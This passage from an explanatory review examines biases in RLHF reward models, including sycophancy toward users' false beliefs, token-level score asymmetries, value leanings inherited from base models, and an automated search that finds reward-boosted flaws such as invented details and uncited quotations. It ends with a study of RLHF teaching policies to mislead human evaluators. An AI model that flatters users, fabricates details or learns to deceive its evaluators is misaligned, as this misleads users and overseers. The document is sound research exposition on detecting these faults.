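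GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", but this label doesn't separate sycophancy from helpfulness. If a user asks for vegetarian recipes, a good answer respects that preference. The regression holds truthfulness and relevance constant, which removes some of this overlap, but the measured effect is probably still a mixture of flattery and ordinary helpfulness. It is also a correlation in existing data, since nobody rewrote answers to agree or disagree with the user and asked people to choose again.

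### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

A second experiment tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. They range from the claim that vaccines are dangerous, in the easiest level, to the claim that Georgia grows the most peaches of any US state, in the hardest. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception as a belief and asked for a comment.

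The preference model scored three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- a helpful correction, which also explained why the user was wrong
- a sycophantic reply, a paragraph arguing convincingly for the misconception

The preference model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

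The 95% figure is more striking than the 45% figure but less informative, because it compares a polished paragraph with a single curt sentence, so length, detail and tone could account for much of it. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison between two full paragraphs. Even there, the sycophantic reply had an advantage, because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that an earlier preference model scored highest. They did this to imitate a very capable flatterer.

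Neither figure separates the effect of agreeing with the user from the effect of persuasive writing. Separating them would also require scoring the same paragraphs after a prompt in which the user expresses no opinion. If the false paragraph still scored higher, the preference model would be favouring well-written falsehoods, which is a different fault from sycophancy and needs a different fix.

The team also showed each pair of replies, one sycophantic and one a helpful correction, to five crowd-workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up. The workers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so enjoying being agreed with can't explain their mistakes. Some presumably couldn't tell which reply was true.

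### The same preference model with a different prompt

To see how the Claude 2 preference model would affect a policy, the researchers needed a comparison model that rewarded honesty more. They made one without any training by adding an exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for an accurate answer that ignores the user's own opinions and mistakes, and the assistant agrees. The preference model then scored the final answer with this exchange included. They called the result the "non-sycophantic" preference model, although its weights are the same as the original's.

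The researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used each preference model to pick the best answer from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: kinder feedback on texts the user likes, wrong answers that follow the user's guess, and poem analyses that repeat the user's mistake about who wrote the poem.

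The ordinary preference model consistently chose more sycophantic answers than the prompted one. But as N grew, two of the three kinds of sycophancy, wrong answers and repeated mistakes, became less common under the ordinary model too, so on those tasks it did better than picking an answer at random. Whether such a preference model "rewards sycophancy" depends on whether its choices are compared with the prompted model's choices or with the other answers available. For a policy in training, the relevant comparison is with the other answers the policy might have given.

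The gap was much larger in a harder test. The team prompted the helpful-only model to argue for each misconception, sampled 4,096 answers, and compared the preference model's pick with that of an ideal judge, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one. On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal judge still picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. The Claude 2 preference model picked one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model scored a sycophantic answer highest even though at least one of the 4,096 answers refuted the claim. The prompted version did somewhat better than the ordinary one, which suggests that part of the failure came not from a lack of knowledge but from a default score that gave too little weight to what the network could already recognise.

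Best-of-N selection only shows which responses a preference model would pick. Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and found that biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. They repeated the measurement on an older 52-billion-parameter model, studied by Perez and colleagues, that Anthropic had trained against a different preference model. In that model, biased feedback and wrong answers increased, but repeated mistakes showed no clear trend.

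This is better evidence than most studies of reward models can offer, since it comes from real training runs. But nobody trained a second Claude 2 against the prompted preference model as a control, so the increase in sycophancy could also have come from the choice of training prompts or from some other incentive in the score. Sycophancy was also already present when reinforcement learning began. The researchers conclude only that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, and this one did not.

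### Newer reward models

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied similar questions in three open reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took prompts from the test set that Sharma's team had released, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Each reward model then scored all 128 answers.

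On about 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with a false belief had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models.

The team then applied best-of-N sampling to a separate language model. Picking from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others, so an overall average would have hidden both effects.

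The language model wrote the agreeing and correcting answers under different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging style. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. They compared an existing pair of models instead of training a new one against one of the three reward models, so this result is only loosely connected to the scores.

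Their theory explains why average scores can mislead. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that agree with the user. Under the optimal policy, this share changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers of each kind and $Z$ is the same average over all answers. If the starting model always corrects the user, or never does, the share cannot change. Otherwise, everything depends on which $m$ is larger, and the exponential gives the few highest-scoring answers a lot of influence.

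Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the most charming 10% score 1.5. Agreeing answers then have the lower average score, −0.3. But at β = 0.5, $m_{\text{agree}}$ is about 2.3 and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is 1. If 30% of answers agreed with the user before training, about 50% would afterwards, even though a developer who checked only the average scores would have expected sycophancy to fall.

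### Raters, learning errors and the starting model

A preference model could come to reward flattery because of the raters' choices, errors in learning those choices, or the language model it was built on. The evidence is strongest for the raters' choices, but it doesn't rule out the other two sources.

Besides the regression on Anthropic's data, Yang and colleagues found that the preference data of three open language models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, leans towards sycophancy. They used Perez's questions to find a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and checked that adding it to the activations could change how sycophantic the model was. In all three datasets, chosen answers were on average further along this direction than rejected ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 language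 models that also found that preference datasets reward "social" sycophancy, meaning answers that protect the user's self-image.

Shapira and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and raters who fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing one. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. For example, suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are dreadful, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09. The team also conjectures, though nobody has tested it yet, that raters' bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the prompt's mistake.

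Learning errors are harder to isolate. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) created the conditions for them by adding a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. A standard reward model trained on this data was generally less accurate on natural examples than reward models trained with methods meant to resist such shortcuts. This shows that a reward model can rely on flattery more than the data justify, but not how often that happens with unaltered data. The reward model's size may also matter. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a small Skywork reward model switched to the user's wrong answer on 60% of the mathematics questions it had otherwise judged correctly, compared with 25% for a larger one. Shapira's three reward models showed no such improvement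 with size, but they came from different developers.

The case for the starting model rests mostly on policies. Yang's team ran Perez's questions on every published stage of their three models. The figures are the percentage of answers that sided with the user:

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
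| OLMo 3 | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Tülu 3 | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across these questions and two other tests, preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is a serious objection to the common view that RLHF is the main cause of sycophancy.

It is a weaker objection to the claim that preference data reward sycophancy. An incentive can exist in the data and have little effect on a policy that is already sycophantic most of the time. These models were also trained with DPO or a variant of it, without a separate preference model. And much of the data for the earlier fine-tuning came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced these models indirectly. Yang and colleagues say they cannot trace this influence.

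Even the results for pretrained models are disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that Perez's team found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that a later attempt to find it in OpenAI's pretrained models failed.

A policy's behaviour after pretraining is only indirect evidence about a preference model built on the same network. A direct test would train preference models from different starting points on the same comparisons. The Qwen and Llama experiment by Wang and colleagues came close to this, and the choice of starting model made little difference to sycophancy in that one pair of small reward models.

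## Scoring every one-token answer in ten open reward models

Researchers designed the tests for sycophancy because they already suspected it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models without a particular behaviour in mind. They chose a question that can be answered in one word, scored every possible one-token answer, and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The method uses only the models' scores, not their activations.

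### Every token as an answer

The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer. A model built on Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. These include word fragments, foreign words, emoji and bits of code. All the answers share one prompt, so their scores are directly comparable. Scoring every two-token answer was infeasible, because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion of them.

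The team scored every one-token answer with ten open-weight reward models. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Six have a Llama base and four a Gemma base. The table shows the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for two of the models, which one developer trained on the same preference data. It leaves out slurs and near-duplicates.

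| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |
| … | | … | |
| murderers | −9.50 | .startswith | −11.00 |
| Hitler | −9.56 | jihadists | −11.06 |
| rape | −9.63 | homosexuals | −11.31 |
| raping | −9.63 | .assertFalse | −11.43 |

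The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The lowest-scoring answers are mostly violence and abuse for the Gemma-based model and mostly stray computer code for the Llama-based one. Because the two models were trained on the same preference data, this difference is more likely to come from their base models than from that training. Christian and colleagues instead suggest that the first list reflects training for harmlessness and the second training for helpfulness.

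For comparison, the team ranked tokens by the probabilities that ordinary chat models assign to them. Those lists were harder to interpret because many of the top tokens were words that merely begin a sentence, such as "The" and "A".

### How far the ten models agree

The researchers compared the reward models with people as well as with each other, using EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. The reward models scored about 7,500 of the same items as answers to a slightly reworded question.

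The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Leaving ties aside, two reward models therefore put a random pair in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model and the users do so about 65% of the time. "Unconditional love" ranked first for five of the ten models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

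The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because the website's users are volunteers, they see pictures, and ranking something higher is not quite the same as calling it the greatest thing ever. The gap between reward models doesn't have these problems, since they all scored answers to the same question. Developers who swap one high-ranking reward model for another may therefore change what training rewards more than they expect.

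The researchers also tried to predict which models would agree. In their best regression, closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard was a much stronger predictor than sharing a base model, with a coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.05. These two factors are hard to separate with only ten models, because the three highest-ranked were all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters and the next six all had a Llama base.

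### Asymmetry, framing and common words

In all ten models, most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" scores about seven standard deviations above the average token, while the lowest-scoring token is only about three below it. This is partly expected, because most tokens are fragments that make no sense as an answer. But the asymmetry also appears among real words. The team took a word list common in psychology research, with ratings from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive), and fitted separate slopes of score against rating for the positive and negative words. In eight of the ten models, the score rose more per rating point among positive words than among negative ones.

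Christian and colleagues worry that a reward model with little sensitivity at the negative end will be poor at steering a policy away from harm. They suggest the cause may be that raters are asked only for the better answer. Neither idea has been tested, and the first is doubtful. To keep a policy from answering "Hitler", a reward model must score that answer well below acceptable ones, and here the gap is 14 points. Whether "Hitler" scores above or below "murderers" hardly matters. Small gaps at the top matter much more. "LOVE" beats "miracle" by only 0.7 points, but at β = 0.2 the optimal policy multiplies the probability of "LOVE" relative to "miracle" by about 33.

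When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words correctly scored higher. The steeper slope also moved to the negative words, but in only five of the ten models. The team compares this with a human framing effect. When people choose between a bland holiday and one with strong attractions and strong drawbacks, they tend to pick the second both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel.

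More unexpectedly, many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few scored well on both, among them "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, "disputed" and "opinion" ranked just behind "LIFE" and "LOVE" as the greatest thing ever. These rankings suggest an incentive to avoid committing to an answer, at least on questions of taste.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Because positive words are more common in English, the researchers repeated the analysis with each word's emotional value held constant. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant effect.

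| Question asks for | Common words score higher | Same, with emotional value held constant |
|---|---|---|
| the greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| the best thing | 10 | 2 |
| the worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare the effect to mere exposure, the human tendency to like what is familiar, and suspect that word frequencies from pretraining affect the score. They say this may help explain why chatbots sound generic. The evidence is weak for the "best" question, where the effect mostly disappears after the correction, and stronger for the "worst" question. Rare words may also score lower because they are stranger replies to a simple question.

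### Low scores for groups of people

"Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of roughly 128,000 tokens in GRM-Llama3.2-3B, and "blacks" was near the bottom in GRM-Gemma2-2B. Users of the website EloEverything ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while its average rank among the reward models was 6,591st. For "Human sexual activity", the corresponding ranks were 45th and 5,913th.

Christian and colleagues suggest harmlessness training as the likely explanation, but they did not test it. If words for minority groups occur mostly in hostile texts, and raters reject those texts, a reward model can learn to penalise the words themselves. Researchers had already found this fault in hate-speech detectors, which flag harmless sentences that contain words such as "Muslim". The reward models' developers document their training data too poorly for outsiders to trace the cause.

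In a search for the worst two- and three-token answers, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring replies to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. A reward model that had learned to treat a group as bad should score its name higher when the question asks for something bad. A low score on both questions fits a penalty for mentioning the group at all. The penalty may extend to any sensitive topic, since the Skywork model's bottom twenty also include "Syria", "Venezuela" and "cigarettes", and those of another model, ArmoRM, include both "Democrats" and "Republicans".

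Words for minorities may score low because almost any group of people is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. "Pathologist" has exactly the same score as "blacks" in GRM-Gemma2-2B, and another model's twenty lowest-scoring answers include "airlines" and "semesters". A better test would compare words for minorities with words for majorities, such as "homosexuals" with "heterosexuals", in sentences where either would be natural.

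### What one token can show

Policies rarely answer in one token, and reward models learn from comparisons between much longer texts. Some results look like accidents of scoring answers so unlike most of the training data. In one Llama-based model, the end-of-text marker had the second-highest score, and a piece of code, ".Nullable", was in the top ten. These scores can't affect a policy that never produces those answers.

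Christian and colleagues took a first step towards longer answers by running Greedy Coordinate Gradient on GRM-Gemma2-2B. Other researchers had designed this algorithm to find text that breaks a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a string of placeholder tokens, uses the network's gradients to propose replacements, and keeps those that move the score in the desired direction. It does not try every combination, so it finds answers that score very high or very low but are not guaranteed to be the highest or lowest.

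Among the longer answers, strings of code still scored lowest, down to −17, and answers that called the question subjective still did well, especially when the question asked for the worst thing. The longer answers also showed a weakness of the one-token ranking, since presentation can outweigh the choice of word. Adding one or two decorative tokens, often emoji in these searches, raised "LOVE" from 4.6 to 9.0, a gain several times the gap between the first and twentieth words on the original list.

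Many of the highest-scoring strings were barely English. One answer to "What is the best thing ever?" scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", while one for the worst thing ended "This famous response WINS!" A policy that starts from a good language model would almost never write these, so they show what can score highly more than what training would produce. The team did not formally test the framing results or the agreement with people on longer answers. Later work searched for biases in full-length answers.

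### Freedom and love

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the same five researchers and two others examined the contrast between "freedom" in one model and "LOVE" in another. They took word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion, from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". They also replaced the single question with 54 variants, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

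Among the same ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). The contrast was clearer at the top of the rankings, where the ten best tokens of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

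A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave similar results for the positive questions. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, only the difference for care reversed, so the other four differences are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

These ten reward models differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion, and their training data vary too. The researchers therefore looked for the same contrast in the language models themselves, ranking words by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as an answer. They found it there, and also in the versions that had only been pretrained, so Google's and Meta's later fine-tuning can't be the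 whole cause.

They then reversed the formula for the optimal policy, as DPO does, to find which reward would turn one language model, π₁, into another, π₂:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the tokens with the highest implied reward are those that would have to become more likely to turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio is dominated by junk, though. A token with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma gets a log ratio of 6.9, even though neither model would ever use it. So the team weighted the ratio by the token's average probability, writing $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's:

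$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The junk token now scores about 0.000003. A word that Gemma gives 40% of the time and Llama gives 10% of the time scores −0.35. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and exactly those ten words came out at the top.

For the original question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest value among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

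### Training from different bases on identical data

Matching patterns in a base model and a reward model don't prove that one causes the other. To test for causation, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. This was a direct test for agency and communion, of a kind the debate over the origins of sycophancy lacks.

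During training on Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

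The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one. It still differed from both of the others at 106,000 comparisons.

The two GRM models from the table at the start of this section still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. The threshold of 100,000 is therefore specific to two small models, two kinds of value and one training method, with only one reward model for each combination of base model and training data.

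These experiments are strong evidence that a reward model's scores depend on the base model it was trained from, as well as on people's choices. They are weaker evidence about how chatbots behave, because the team didn't train a policy on any of the scores. If a policy and its reward model share a base model, that model's biases could enter training twice. The policy would start with them, and the drift penalty would keep it close to that starting point, while the reward model's scores could also favour them.

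### Whose opinions earn high scores

Word lists show how reward models differ from each other, but not whose opinions their scores resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares reward models with people using questions from American opinion surveys. The main dataset has 493 questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Seven open reward models scored each permitted answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages by giving each answer a share proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score.

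The next step was to compare these percentages with a group's real answers. For a question with $N$ ordered options, such as "very worried" to "not at all worried", the match is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps by which answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a reward model puts everything on the first of four options and a group puts everything on the third, $W$ is 2 and the match is 1/3. Averaging over all questions gives the final figure.

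The choice of reward model affected this figure more than the choice of group did. On a second dataset, a related measure based on people's opinions of chatbot answers put the match with all respondents together at 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven models. But the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. People from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000 matched well. People with strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups matched poorly.

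Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions, but the measure allows another explanation. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which are closest to the answers of the most divided group. Groups whose members mostly agree, as people with strong ideologies often do, would then match poorly whatever the reward model had learned. Comparing each group with a reward model that scores every option the same would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect.

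Stereotyping varied more between models. One test describes two people and asks which of them did something, often without giving enough information to tell. The Beaver project's reward model never gave its highest score to the answer "unknown", while a small OpenAssistant model did so most of the time. On a second test, two of the seven models clearly favoured stereotyped sentences over their opposites. The models were all less accurate on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

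Elle also tried to steer the scores by describing the target group in the prompt and asking for that group's point of view. These additions had small effects, and most of the reward models matched the target groups better without them. An added exchange had made Claude 2's preference model less sycophantic, but that exchange was a request for accuracy, not for a particular group's point of view.

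## An automated search for biases in Skywork's reward model

Word lists and survey questions reveal only the preferences that researchers thought to look for, and most counterfactual tests have the same limit. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, wrote down 15 properties of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each property, they had GPT-4o take pairs of answers and make the higher-scoring one worse on that property or the lower-scoring one better. They called an edited answer a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's choice and a semifactual if it didn't. In one example, a user asks for advice on school exams. Making the higher-scoring answer vague lowered its score but left it ahead, while making it encourage cheating put it behind.

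Repeating this over many pairs shows which properties most often determine a reward model's choices. But counting reversals doesn't fully measure how much the model rewards a property. If a property adds two points to an answer that is three points behind, the choice stays the same, although two points can matter a great deal in training. The method also can't find properties that aren't on the list.

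In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model write the list instead. They searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is newer than the Skywork models in the earlier examples. This model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in early 2026, according to *One Bias After Another*. The search used the reward model's scores, not its activations, and the team did not train a policy against those scores.

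### A score that rises when the answer gets worse

For a property $A$, the team measured the average change in score from adding it:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y_{\text{with } A}) - r(y_{\text{without } A})\,\big],$$

where the two texts are versions of one answer and the average runs over many questions and answers. A second language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as the judge. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the property. A property counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above 0 and $J(A)$ is below 0.5. The second condition is needed because plenty of good properties raise the score too.

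The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams, and generated user questions for each. They ran this search on each topic separately:

1. Six chat models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions, and the reward model scored the answers.
2. A language model read several answers to the same question, sorted by score, and proposed properties that were more common among the high scorers. The team reversed the scores it saw, so that the reward model's favourites looked like the worst answers. This steered it towards properties that seem like flaws. The first round started with 64 candidates.
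3. For each candidate, a language model made the smallest edit that would give an answer the property. The unedited answer served as the version without it.
4. The search dropped up to 40% of the candidates, those with the lowest $R(A)$, and then up to 30% of the remainder, those with the highest $J(A)$. From the rest it kept about 16, favouring candidates that no rival beat on both measures.
5. A language model wrote four variations of each survivor, with the survivor's history and the other candidates in view. Variations and survivors then competed in the next round.

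After five rounds and 320 candidates, at most ten remained per topic. The team tested these on new questions with three rewriting models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). An effect counted as significant only if it held with at least two of the three models.

### Ten biases from twenty topics

The search produced 17 candidates across seven of the 20 topics. For ten candidates, both the rise in score and the judge's preference against them were significant. The ranges below cover the three rewriters.

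| Questions about | Property added to the answer | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Short clarifications in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
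| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
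| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

Some of these biases would matter if a policy learned them. In an example of the last one, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert. The original answer only refuses, while the edited one also lists what gives people away, such as nervous behaviour and mismatched identification. Praising the vigilance of someone who believes in a conspiracy theory is close to the sycophancy that Anthropic's researchers studied, but this search found it without being given a list of biases to test.

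### Where the triple spaces came from

"Triple spaces between words" is the oddest entry and the one the judge favoured least. It is unlikely to have come from the sampled answers, since a check found it in 0.0% of them. Instead, it developed from earlier candidates over repeated rounds. In each round, a language model wrote variations of the remaining candidates, and the search kept those that scored well in the tests.

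Two further experiments support the idea that variation matters for rare properties. In the first, the team planted biases to test whether the proposal step would detect them. They used one reward model in both roles and picked three properties that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. When an answer had the property, they added a fixed amount to its score in one role and subtracted the same amount in the other, then added random noise. The proposal step could still suggest the right property when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. The property's frequency mattered more, and detection worked best when many answers had the property and many lacked it. The step could not detect a property that was absent from every sample. The detection rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials, and the experiment tested only the first step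 of the search.

The second experiment compared the full search with a flat one that proposed 320 candidates at once and kept the best, which the team calls best-of-N search. (It selects descriptions of properties, not answers.) They ranked the surviving properties by $R(A)$ and added up

$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\, \langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big),$$

where $e_i$ is a vector representing the meaning of property $i$'s description. The bracket shrinks a property's contribution if it resembles a stronger one, so ten wordings of the same bias count for little more than one. Five rounds with four variations each did best, three rounds with eight variations came second, and the flat search came last. The team could afford only one run of each, and only six topics produced anything to compare, so this is suggestive at best.

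The effect of triple spaces also depends on the topic. When the researchers tested all 20 topics, triple spaces added 2.37 points on conspiracy theories and 2.31 on questions about the model's consciousness, but subtracted 2.34 points on explanations of science and 3.68 on workplace emails. The average is only about +0.07 with every topic weighted equally, so these results don't show that the reward model favors triple spaces in general.

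Nobody knows why the sign changes. The largest gains are on topics where chatbots often refuse or hedge, so one guess is that the odd spacing disguises stock phrases the reward model has learned to penalise. Explaining the change probably requires looking at activations. Wang and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders early on to find undesirable features that raise the score. They found this less fruitful than the search but still consider it viable.

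### Invented details about events that never happened

One topic consists of questions about plausible events the researchers made up, such as whether a newspaper had quietly corrected an opinion poll on its website but not in print. A truthful answer is that the model can't confirm this. One edit added a quote from the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe": "That's false."

After testing uncited quotations, the team tested invented details more broadly. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a predicted chance of about 93% that a person would pick the answer with invented details. For this test, the rewriter had to keep the answer's length and tone, and could not turn a refusal into an attempt to help or the reverse. Without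 these constraints, a reward model might score the invented version higher merely for being longer or for trying to answer.

Unlike the bias involving spaces, this one has an obvious possible origin. Raters comparing two answers about an obscure event often can't check either, and the more specific one looks better informed. The search can't establish whether Skywork's training comparisons contain this preference.

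### Which biases would a policy find?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because the text that triggers them is so unlike what it normally writes. The formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies an answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, gives a rough idea of how much this matters if we assume that β = 1 and that each property's effect on the score is independent of everything else in the answer.

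As an illustration, if 5% of a policy's answers to such questions contain invented details, a bonus of 2.52 multiplies their weight by about 12.4 and raises their share to about 40%. For uncited quotations, the measured starting rate is 1.6% of the sampled answers, and a bonus of 1.2 points would raise it to about 5%.

Triple spaces are almost absent from answers to begin with. On questions from users who hold a misconception, they add 0.41 points to the reward, which would raise a frequency of one in a million answers to 1.5 in a million. Even the 2.37 points they add on conspiracy theories would raise it to only about 11 in a million.

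With a weaker drift penalty of β = 0.2, a bonus of 2.37 multiplies the habit's weight by about 140,000, so the one-in-a-million habit makes up 12% of the optimal policy's output. A real training run might never sample the habit, though.

The weakest assumption is that a property occurs independently of an answer's other features. When a policy makes things up, its answers may also be longer, more confident or worse organised than its honest ones, and the training signal depends on the score of the whole answer. The researchers considered defining $R(A)$ as the score difference between answers that naturally have a property and answers that don't, which would have captured some of these effects. They rejected this definition because rare properties would need too many samples.

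The Qwen and Llama experiment with small policies comes closest to directly testing the incentive to invent details. But those policies already invented details most of the time before training, so there was little room for an increase.

### Evidence that convinces people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy with PPO on questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. They did this with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

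Thirty-five paid evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. They could see the passage but didn't know whether an argument came from before or after training.

In a parallel experiment, a policy wrote Python programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The policy received a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The team used this rule instead of a reward model and designed it to imitate how people check code.
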